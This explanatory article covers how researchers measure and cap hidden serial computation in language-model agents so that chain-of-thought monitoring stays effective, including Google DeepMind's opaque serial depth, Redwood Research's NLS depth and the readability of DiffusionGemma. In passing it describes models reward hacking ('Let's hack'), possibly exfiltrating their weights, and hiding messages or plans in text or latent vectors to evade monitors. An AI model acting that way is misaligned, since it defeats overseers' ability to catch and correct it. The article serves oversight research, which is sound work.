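# Limiting Hidden Computation Between Readable Steps in AI Agents

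## Hidden and written reasoning in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and produces text that the surrounding software carries out as an action, such as searching the web or running a line of code. The software returns the result to the model as input, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task. Most current agents also write out reasoning between actions, called the chain of thought. Developers read it, or run other programs over it, to find out what an agent is about to do and why.

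A language-model agent's written reasoning shows only part of the computation behind its actions. The model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and only its final output is in words. In most current systems the hidden part is short, because the network runs only once to produce each piece of text. Some newer designs lengthen it by feeding the network's vectors back into it many times and returning to ordinary language only at set points, such as when the agent names its next subgoal or issues a command. A developer of such an agent might want to cap the hidden computation between those points, and would then need to know whether the cap holds and how much it reduces the agent's ability.

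### Layers, tokens and the key-value cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that perform the same kinds of operation with different learned numbers. A modern frontier model has around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. The first layer receives a vector that represents the latest token. Each layer revises the vector and passes it to the next, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. In an ordinary language model, each pass yields one token, which the software adds to the text before starting the next pass.

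Each pass also needs the earlier text, which layers access through attention. A layer at the current position looks up vectors from earlier positions and mixes in the relevant ones. The software stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. For each earlier position and each layer, the cache holds a key, which the lookup matches against, and a value, which the lookup returns.

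An ordinary transformer's cache carries a great deal of unwritten information forward, but the order of the layers prevents it from holding a long train of thought. The entries that layer 40 looks up come from the output of layer 39 at earlier positions. If the network works out a result at layer 90, only layers 91 and above can retrieve it from the cache at later positions. Information in the cache moves along the text and up the stack but never down. In a stack of 100 layers, a chain of dependent steps carried through the cache therefore ends after at most 100 layers, however many tokens the model has processed. An ordinary transformer can send a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by turning it into a token, which enters the next pass at layer 1.

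### Serial and parallel computation

How much this restriction matters depends on the task. In parallel computation, many steps can happen at once because none depends on another. For example, thirty volunteers counting thirty boxes of ballots can take one box each and finish in about a thirtieth of the time one person would need. In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before. If the same thirty people went on a treasure hunt where each clue gave the location of the next, they would finish no faster than one person.

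A forward pass consists of relatively few sequential operations, each of which does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, counts five large operations in each layer that must run one after another. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in long chains of vectors that people cannot read.) Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, can therefore perform only 470 of these operations in sequence before it has to produce a token.

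Some useful problems probably cannot be solved in a few sequential steps, however much computation runs in parallel. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions under uncertainty. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, no short parallel procedure solves this problem in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass, and they propose "opaque serial depth" as a measure of the longest chain of hidden steps.

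### The argument that long reasoning must appear in text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, bases a safety argument on this structure. When a task needs more dependent steps than a transformer can perform in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, where its lower layers can read them. The chain of thought on such a task must therefore contain some information that the model uses. The paper adds that people can by default understand this information, because models learn what words mean from human writing and tend to keep using them that way. Korbak and colleagues call these two properties together the externalized reasoning property. If the worst things an agent could do, such as secretly copying its own weights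 out of a company's computers, take long planning, then someone who reads the chain of thought has a chance to catch the plan.

The paper distinguishes this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which helps overseers. In earlier experiments, for example, models wrote phrases like "Let's hack" before cheating. But models might lose this habit if training penalizes long answers or if they know that someone is monitoring their reasoning. The necessity is a more reliable basis for oversight because it depends on how the model's layers connect.

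Only part of this argument is well supported. It is close to a theorem that standard transformers must pass a long serial chain of reasoning through tokens. But the claim that those tokens keep their ordinary meaning rests on observations of current training, and Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers regardless of how it reached them, could make the text drift from legible English. The argument also doesn't show that a model will write down the incriminating part of a plan, and the paper leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

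Capping the length of the hidden chain limits only one ingredient of reasoning, the number of serial steps, and a better network can do more within the same number of layers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that models which predict text more accurately after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectural changes. Pachocki et al. expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. The amount of thinking that fits under a fixed cap can therefore grow from one generation of models to the next.

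### Latent steps

A latent step removes the compulsory stop at text. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, express the difference in a single equation. Let h be the top layer's vector at the current position, and e the vector that enters the bottom layer in the next pass. Then

- in text mode, e = Emb(y), where the software draws the token y from the probabilities that h yields and Emb(y) is the vector that stands for y;
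- in latent mode, e = h.

A latent step is a forward pass whose output goes back into the network as a vector, not as a readable token. This lets hidden computation continue from the last layer back to the first, which an ordinary transformer does not allow, and each latent step lengthens the hidden chain by one full pass. A latent span is an unbroken run of latent steps between two pieces of text.

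Designers want latent steps partly because a token holds so little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, roughly the size of one number inside the network, while the vector behind that choice contains thousands of such numbers. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that most tokens in a long chain of thought serve grammar and continuity rather than reasoning, and that each one requires a full forward pass plus a conversion from vector to token and back. Zou and colleagues report that their agent, HybridAgent, uses 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens than the systems they compared it with.

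The gain from passing hidden vectors between steps instead of tokens is smaller than the difference in bits suggests. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that compressing a vector into a token may discard mostly information that later steps would never use, and may let the lower layers specialize in processing new input rather than information left over from the previous pass. Hidden vectors also make training harder. A developer can train an ordinary transformer on all the tokens of a passage at once because the passage already exists. With hidden vectors, each position needs the finished vector from the one before, which removes much of that parallelism.

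Overseers also have simpler reasons to prefer text. They can read it before the agent acts, and a monitoring program that finds a suspicious passage in the chain of thought can block the action, replace it with a safer one or refer the case to a person. Such monitoring can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recalls that OpenAI credited this monitoring with catching misaligned behavior while a new model was still in training. Developers also use the text for ordinary debugging. None of this is possible with a vector of several thousand numbers unless someone can translate it, and the science of translating such vectors is young.

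Korbak and colleagues suggested that researchers look into hybrids that keep some reasoning visible while they use hidden computation for the rest.

### Text checkpoints and latent budgets

In such a hybrid, a text checkpoint is a point where the agent must write its goal, subgoal or action in ordinary language before it continues. The latent budget is the maximum number of latent steps, or repeated loops through the layers, that the design allows between two checkpoints.

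Suppose an agent must find out why a company's nightly sales report failed and fix it. Its input already contains the error log and the program's files, and its network has 100 layers (all numbers here are illustrative). In the all-text version, the agent first writes 400 tokens of reasoning, noting that the totals are blank, the exchange-rate table is empty, and the job that fills the table stopped at midnight because a password had expired. It then writes the repair commands. An overseer can follow the diagnosis line by line, and no hidden chain is longer than 100 layers. In the all-latent version, the agent takes 80 latent steps and then writes the same commands. The overseer sees the repair but not the diagnosis, and the hidden chain is 8,100 layers long, because it runs through the 80 latent steps and the pass that produces the first written token.

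The third version has a latent budget of eight. The agent writes "find the step that failed", takes up to eight latent steps, writes "the exchange-rate table is empty; check the job that fills it", takes up to eight more, and continues this way for ten spans. An overseer gets ten short statements, which have fewer words than the all-text version but enough to notice if the agent starts to read payroll files. The longest hidden chain seems to be nine passes, or 900 layers.

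The hidden chain stays at nine passes only if the software deletes the latent steps' entries from the key-value cache at each checkpoint and rebuilds the rest of the cache from the written text alone. Otherwise the next span can look up those entries. The entries from the last latent step already lie at the end of a long chain, and the new span extends that chain without going through the written subgoal. Over ten spans the hidden chain reaches 81 passes, as if the agent had written nothing on the way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts the same way. For a model with latent reasoning, it multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps in the whole rollout, meaning everything the model generates on one task. HybridAgent instead keeps the latent entries as its working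 memory from one turn to the next.

An ordinary reasoning model already mixes hidden and written computation. It does the least possible hidden computation per token, with one pass through the layers and no latent steps. A single token seldom states a subgoal, but it still breaks the chain of hidden computation. As a result, by Sheffield and colleagues' count, the hidden depth of an entire rollout is no greater than that of one pass at the longest input the model accepts, even if the agent summarizes its own notes or exchanges written messages with other agents.

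Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has described today's practice as following a looser limit, where models do no more than 100,000 heavy serial operations in a row without passing through a format that people can understand, such as tokens. At 470 operations per pass, this would allow about 210 passes in a row. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* treats this limit as too far from what current models do and lowers it to 10,000 operations, or about 21 passes.

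The first question to settle is whether a developer can specify and enforce a limit on hidden computation between readable steps. The specification has to define what counts as readable text and which paths through the network count toward the total, and both Google DeepMind and Redwood Research have proposed rules for this. The second question is how much better an agent would perform with a higher limit or no limit.

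Existing designs differ in where they put hidden computation. Looped transformers run some of their layers several times before they emit a token, so the natural limit is a number of loops per token. According to Hashim, an unnamed source told The Information in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Coconut, a method from Meta, replaces some written reasoning steps with short latent spans. HybridAgent thinks in latent spans and writes its tool calls, and some robots write a subgoal in words and compute the movement in hidden states. The most direct evidence of how limits on hidden computation would affect capability comes from experiments that forbid a model to write any reasoning and measure what it can still do.

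## Google DeepMind's measure of hidden serial computation

A developer who wants to cap hidden computation needs a unit to measure it. Layers are an imprecise unit because the word "layer" has no exact meaning. A transformer layer contains an attention lookup, several matrix multiplications and several normalizations, which rescale a vector to a standard size. A developer could count all of these as one layer or as half a dozen, and a new architecture might have nothing that resembles a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count the steps in the longest chain of arithmetic operations in which each depends on the one before. They took this measure from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware different problems require.

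### Depth as the longest path through a circuit

A circuit, in this theory, is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter on input wires, pass through gates that each perform one simple operation, and leave from output gates. The wires never loop back. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate took one second and any number of gates could work at once, the calculation would take as many seconds as the circuit's depth.

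Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs until one total remains, takes three rounds. In general, a sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Neural networks consist mostly of very large sums, so logarithms appear in almost every depth calculation.

The depth also depends on what a single gate may do. A gate that could run a whole network would make every network one step deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate:

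- an operation that combines two numbers and gives the same result however a longer series is grouped, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two;
- a function of one number whose pieces are analytic, which means that a power series can represent each piece. An example is ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

They assume that all numbers have the same fixed precision. An architecture with far more digits per number would need a different calculation.

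Programmers can arrange the same arithmetic well or badly, and a wasteful arrangement shouldn't make a network look deeper than it is. The definition therefore uses the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f and have a size polynomial in S, of the longest path in C

Here f is the function that the network computes and S is its number of parameters, or learned numbers. "Polynomial in S" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of S. This condition excludes giant lookup tables, which have an entry for every possible input and can compute any function with a depth of about n, where n is the count of input numbers. Such a table could make a model that reasons in vectors for a very long time look shallower than it is. It would not do this for today's transformers, because their depth is only in the thousands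 and n runs to tens of millions for a long text.

The size condition's polynomial limit is meaningful only for a family of networks that keeps growing, because for one network with a fixed S, any number of gates is within some power of S. Sheffield and colleagues instead use a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates. They argue that a loose limit does little harm, since complexity theorists doubt that modest extra width can generally reduce depth by much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition may allow artificial shortcuts they haven't thought of. For practical decisions, they suggest counting only circuits that experts consider reasonable.

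### Readable points in a long computation

An agent runs its network many times, so to measure a whole rollout, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join copies of the network into one large circuit, in which each copy's outputs feed the inputs of later copies. They mark some points in this circuit as interpretable. The prompt and the final output always count, and so does each written token of an ordinary chain of thought. Each interpretable point is a function of the interpretable points that feed into it, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest of these functions.

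For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of the forward pass that produces the last token, which reads the longest text.

The result can depend heavily on which points are marked, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal test for choosing them. They suggest checking whether a reader who sees only the information at a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning, including questions chosen to make the reader fail. In practice, the reader is usually another language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider how training shaped the information at that point. Like Korbak and colleagues, they expect words to keep their ordinary meaning when a model is trained on human writing. They expect the same when a model is trained to satisfy human raters. This is slightly less certain for a reasoning model's chain of thought, because training also rewards it for solving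 problems. Vectors that training shaped only to help solve problems would probably be unreadable.

A developer can test doubtful text by rewording it and checking whether the model still performs as well. A drop suggests the model was using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing can also hurt performance by itself. Redwood Research's NLS depth replaces much of the judgment this test requires with a fixed rule.

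### Calculating an upper bound

Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network's own code describes one such circuit. The algorithm starts at a readable point, follows every path back toward the inputs until it reaches another readable point, and keeps the largest step count. An operation that combines n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up.

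Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each and gives out one number:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step). The four neurons work at the same time, so the layer takes 2 steps.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4 steps.
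- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3 steps.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add only two steps, one for each sum. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add four steps. Depth therefore depends much more on the number of layers than on their size.

The same method works for Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models. The smallest version has about one billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of these layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. Each of the 22 takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, 68 for four normalizations, and 2 for adding the results back into the running vector. In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text of T tokens, and each layer takes 151 + 2 log₂ T steps. Reading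 in a token, normalizing one last time and scoring the vocabulary add 48 steps. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator | Steps per layer (by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 182 |
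| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 188 |

The largest model has 2.4 times as many layers as the smallest and 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text has little effect on depth, since doubling it adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's total.

The hand calculations can take hours and are easy to get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, draft them from the models' code and then checked the results themselves. They also released a calculator that does them in seconds for networks written in JAX, a programming library for numerical work. It needs only the architecture, not the trained weights, so a developer could run it before training starts. Users have to write their own formula for any operation it doesn't support.

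The calculator's bounds are 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations because it counts operations as the programmer wrote them. For example, programs often compute a weighted sum of six numbers and then add a constant. The calculator counts one step for the multiplications, three for the sum and one for the constant, for a total of five. A person can treat the constant as a seventh term in the sum, which still takes three steps to add up, so the total is four.

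A different choice of gates changes the totals by more than this. Sheffield and colleagues let one gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several small operations can share a gate. They also run much of the normalization in parallel with other work. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of 4,490. A limit of 5,000 steps, for example, would mean little unless the rule also specified the gates and the method of counting. Ratios between models are more informative, if the same method produced both figures.

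### Depth in mixture-of-experts models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the calculator to compare dense transformers, in which every token uses all the parameters, with mixture-of-experts transformers. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. The calculator gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which each token uses 11 billion, and 11,268 steps for the dense Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that a mixture of experts likely reduces depth.

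But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, against Gemma's 48. With 48 such layers, its depth would be about 7,000, so the difference in layers explains about 2,900 of the 7,200 steps between the two models. The researchers also measured it on a text of 512 tokens and Gemma on one of 128,000. By the hand formula, the longer text would add about 450 steps if all 28 layers attended to all of it. Part of the remaining gap may come from three normalizations that not every transformer has. They add 50 steps per layer to Gemma 3 12B and are unrelated to the mixture-of-experts design.

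For Google's next generation of models, the calculator gave the opposite order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. The paper attributes extra depth in the mixture-of-experts figure to a sorting step. The code groups tokens by expert so that each expert can process its tokens in one batch, then restores the original order. The sort only makes the program faster, but the calculator can't remove it. Neither comparison shows how a mixture of experts itself affects depth.

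### How depth grows in different architectures

Exact totals depend on these details, but growth rates show which designs will become much deeper as developers scale them up. L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in the network's vectors, and T is the number of tokens. O(·) means "grows at most in proportion to".

An ordinary transformer with L layers has an opaque serial depth of O(L(log T + log D)). A hidden path crosses each layer once, and the longest sums within a layer are over the D entries of a vector or, in attention, the T tokens of the text.

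A recurrent network passes a hidden vector directly from each position in the text to the next. A hidden path through it can cross at most L layers and T positions, and each move takes about log D steps, so the total is O((L + T) log D), which grows linearly with the length of the text. This formula assumes that the network has to process the positions one after another. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form that needs only a logarithmic number of extra steps. Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

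Each latent step adds a full pass through the model, so a chain of T_cot latent steps has a depth of O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)). Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume here that the latent vectors are unreadable, although they think some might be readable.

For a network of Gemma 3 1B's size, with log₂ D rounded up to 11 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the transformer formula gives 676, the recurrent formula about 361,000, and the formula for 1,000 latent steps 676,000. These figures ignore constant factors. The last formula also covers a latent budget if T_cot is set to the budget plus one, to count the pass that writes the next token. On a network like Gemma 3 27B, a budget of eight latent steps would allow a hidden chain of about 105,000 steps if the software clears the latent entries from the cache at every checkpoint.

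No formula in L, T and D gives a limit for a model with a permanent memory made of vectors, because the model can read a stored vector, compute with it, write the result back and continue from there in a later request. A developer could count every call to the model over the memory's lifetime, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the resulting limit would be too high to give any assurance.

Text diffusion models produce a whole passage at once and then revise it in rounds. If every intermediate draft counts as readable, the depth is that of a single round, no matter how many rounds the model runs. The drafts should be readable if developers train the model one round at a time to produce natural text. If they train it over several rounds together, the early drafts could come to encode information for later rounds in a form people can't read.

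### What complexity theory implies about planning

A low opaque serial depth would help overseers most if dangerous planning required high depth. The theoretical support for this comes from results about what shallow circuits can compute. In the web companion to a paper on serial computation, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues place every problem that a single forward pass can solve in a class called TC⁰. Constant-depth circuits can solve these problems using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. A wider network is still in this class.

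Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their claim about planning in a Markov decision process on a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. The proof shows that this problem is among the hardest to parallelize of those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If there is any problem in that group that parallel computing can't greatly speed up, then it can't greatly speed up this one either. Researchers conjecture that such problems exist but haven't proved it.

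Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a network of fixed depth must fail once planning problems become large enough. It doesn't give the size at which a network with 11,662 steps would fail. It also concerns the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues describe machine learning as largely the discovery of shortcuts that make a problem more reducible than it looked, although every task has some part that no shortcut removes. A plan to copy files without attracting attention might need little serial computation, especially if the model has seen many similar plans in training.

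Depth also measures how much serial computation an architecture permits, and a trained network may use only part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that real computation is often far from the theoretical optimum. Their bounds therefore don't show how well a particular model plans, and nobody has worked out how many steps a particular harmful plan requires. A developer who sets a limit from these figures can know how much hidden depth it allows, but not which plans it prevents.

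### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model, in June 2026. The model passes both a readable draft and hidden vectors from one round to the next, so its measured depth depends almost entirely on whether those vectors count as readable.

The model writes in blocks of 256 tokens, each of which Google calls a canvas. Generation works like this:

1. The software fills the canvas with random tokens.
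2. The network reads the prompt and the whole canvas and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each of the 256 positions. Each position can draw on the positions after it as well as those before it.
3. The software draws a candidate token for each position. It keeps the candidates at positions where the network was confident and puts new random tokens in the rest.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 until its predictions settle, up to 48 rounds in the standard setup. The most probable token at each position then becomes the final text, which the software adds to the prompt before it starts the next canvas.

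Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* presents this as an advantage, because the model can fix earlier mistakes that an ordinary language model could not go back and change.

Alongside the draft, each round passes on one hidden vector per position, which Engels and colleagues call a self-conditioning vector. It is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives "seven" a probability of 60% and "eight" 40%, the draft shows one of the two, or a random token when the network is too unsure, while the hidden vector is a 60–40 blend of both. The probabilities used to compute these vectors take up a lot of memory. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B it*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, recommends at most four simultaneous requests because the software reserves space for 67 million numbers per request (256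 positions times a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens).

Engels and colleagues calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma and of Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model whose architecture it adapts, for a context of 256,000 tokens. If the hidden vectors are unreadable, a chain of hidden computation can run through all 48 rounds, and the bound is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. If the vectors are readable, the chain ends after one round, and the bound falls to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times Gemma 4's. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the 608,016 steps to about a third.

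The formula for repeated rounds implies a ratio closer to 48. The reported ratio is probably lower because of the sorting step in the mixture-of-experts code. Gemma 4's bound includes the computation needed to sort up to 256,000 tokens, while each DiffusionGemma round sorts only 256 new ones.

### Evidence that the hidden vectors are readable

Since each hidden vector is a blend of token vectors, Engels and colleagues tested whether a few tokens could replace the full blend. In one version of the model, they kept the eight most probable tokens at each position, and in another, only tokens with a probability above 3%. They spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens, which erased any pattern in it. Both versions matched the original model on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

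To see which tokens survived, they had the model answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the surviving tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as a recognizable guess if it matched the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away, or if it was close in meaning to one of those. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the surviving tokens were recognizable guesses even in the earliest rounds. Only about a thousand of the 262,000 possible tokens would count as recognizable guesses at any position, so random tokens would rarely have qualified.

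The eight-token version gave weaker evidence. In later rounds the network was often almost certain of one token, and the other seven were close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that these seven tokens carry hidden reasoning.

Even the 3% cutoff preserves the exact probability of every surviving token, and a model could in principle store information in those numbers that a list of the tokens would not reveal. The benchmark scores show only that the model doesn't need the discarded part of the vectors for those tests, and it might still use that part in other situations. A developer could prevent this by leaving the filter on whenever the model runs, which, judging by the benchmarks, would reduce its abilities only slightly.

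Engels and colleagues also ran a published set of tests that measure how much a monitor, which is another language model, can learn from a model's written responses. In some tests, the monitor has to tell whether a hint added to the question changed the answer. In others, it looks for signs of a theorem that any correct solution has to use. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. A test for lying about a completed task was uninformative because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. The responses were many canvases long, and the model can't carry hidden vectors from one canvas to the next, so the tests provide little evidence about what it might conceal within a single canvas.

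An observer can read the drafts and still not understand how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed this as a limitation of their measure, since a readable point shows a snapshot of the computation but not its method. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. By the fourth round the draft answer was 9. Over the next three rounds the model filled in the reasoning further down the canvas and corrected the answer to 8, but an observer would have to infer why the answer changed.

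Sometimes an essential step appears only in the drafts. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the final text would miss the digit that the later numbers depended on. Including the probable tokens from every round would reveal the digit, but the monitor's input would be far longer and take more compute to process.

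Engels and colleagues attribute much of the readability of DiffusionGemma's hidden vectors to the way the model builds them from token vectors, and warn that another design or heavy reinforcement learning could remove that readability. Sheffield and colleagues already count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because its training did not make the hidden vectors correspond clearly to anything people can read. They think methods for interpreting such vectors are useful but unlikely to replace a written chain of thought, and expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

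## Redwood Research's rule for which text counts as a checkpoint

Google DeepMind's measure of hidden serial computation counts the steps between readable points, but experts must judge which points are readable. Sheffield and colleagues replace that judgment with a fixed rule and call the resulting figure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted-node-separated depth". Redwood Research published a first version on its blog in September 2026, and a longer paper followed in November.

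Redwood Research designed the rule so that a developer could apply it before training a model, using only the architecture, the training plan and the settings in which the model will run. The rule therefore has no condition about what the finished model's text looks like.

### Conditions for a readable point

A point in a model's computation counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

- Developers first trained the model to imitate material that people understand, and the point originally produced samples of that material.
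- The point outputs only tokens that took their meaning from this early training.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other type of data.
- Developers have not passed gradients back through the point. A gradient is a calculation of how a tiny change in each number inside a network would affect its errors, and training uses it to adjust the network.

The argument for requiring a model to start from human material is that words keep their ordinary meaning in a model that learned them from people. The requirement excludes models that developed their own symbols purely by solving problems. Human material includes code, data files, images and audio as well as prose. It also includes text from other models that meet the rule, even if that text has become hard to read, because developers often train new models on older models' output. This practice, called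 distillation, leaves a gap in the rule. A model with long hidden chains of computation might learn to conceal messages in its written reasoning, and a shallow model trained on that writing could learn to do the same, even though it would never have developed the ability alone. Sheffield and colleagues don't close this gap, but they ask companies to disclose when they train on the output of high-depth models.

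Without a limit on the kinds of output, a developer could modify an ordinary language model to pass more kinds of output to its next step. Coconut, for example, passes on a whole vector. Abstract chain of thought adds new tokens whose uses are learned in training, so the model reasons in symbols that no dictionary defines. Superposition methods pass on a blend of the vectors for several words, weighted by their probabilities. In each design, the NLS depth is the depth of one pass times the number of reasoning steps.

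The full-bandwidth transformer, another recent design, writes ordinary words and passes a vector alongside them. The words can still count as readable, but the depth stays high because the vector bypasses them. A text checkpoint shortens the hidden chain only if every path goes through it.

The ban on reinterpreting tokens deals with vectors disguised as text. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models in which one writes a description of a vector and the other rebuilds the vector from that description. Researchers use the descriptions to study what a network is doing, but a developer could also build a reasoning system out of the pair:

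1. An ordinary model runs one pass and produces a vector.
2. The describing model converts the vector into a long block of text.
3. The rebuilding model converts the text back into a vector, which enters the ordinary model's next pass.
4. After many such rounds the system answers, and the developer trains all of it to get the answers right.

Sheffield and colleagues count the whole chain of rounds as hidden computation if the blocks of text are long enough to rebuild the vectors almost perfectly, because the system then does the same computation as one that feeds vectors straight back. The developer could delete the text to save time, with almost no effect on the answers. The developer could claim that the depth is only one round, because only normal words pass between rounds and the describing model began with normal pretraining. But training rewards whatever wording rebuilds the vector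 best, so a paragraph that seems to be about gardening could encode a list of coordinates.

The same condition excludes a system that samples several tokens, adds their vectors and feeds the sum to the model. Each token is an ordinary word, but such sums don't appear in human text and have no plain meaning. Whether a token counts as readable can therefore depend on how later steps use it. The rule permits ordinary reinforcement learning, which can also shift how a model uses words, because this training doesn't predictably turn the words into a code for something else. Someone may have to judge whether the rule allows a novel design.

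When an ordinary language model draws a token, the draw blocks gradients, since a slight change in a probability either leaves the token unchanged or swaps it for a different one. Reinforcement learning therefore has to try out whole pieces of text and favor the ones that worked, which keeps its search close to what the pretrained model would write. If gradients could pass through, training could adjust each output in tiny steps toward whatever helps the next layer, even if the result meant nothing to a person. The other conditions probably rule this out already, but Sheffield and colleagues list it separately because it is an especially likely route to unreadable reasoning. For example, a model that reasons in pictures already outputs continuous numbers, so training could gradually turn the pictures into an arbitrary code without adding a new kind of output.

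Gradients can also carry information during a task. In test-time training, a model keeps updating its parameters as it works, and an update based on the last layer's output can affect the first layer of every later pass. Sheffield and colleagues count these updates as part of the hidden chain, though they think a reasonable rule could exempt the simplest version, in which the model only learns to predict the text in front of it. They don't count training between tasks, and they treat the people and computers an agent works with as outside the system.

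### Calculating NLS depth

Once the readable points are fixed, the longest chain between them gives the depth, much as in DeepMind's method but with gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For an ordinary transformer, the result is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (the number of entries in the network's main vectors), S is the context length in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Doubling the width adds four steps per layer, and doubling the context adds one. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of a million tokens, the formula gives 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300 steps.

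Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues also counted this model's steps operation by operation and got 1,954. The two figures differ by only 1%, partly because the formula's errors happen to offset each other. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, so it overcounts by six steps in each of the 22 layers that see only the latest 512 tokens. It also undercounts every layer by three steps, partly because of Gemma's extra normalizations, and leaves out the 32 steps that choose the next token.

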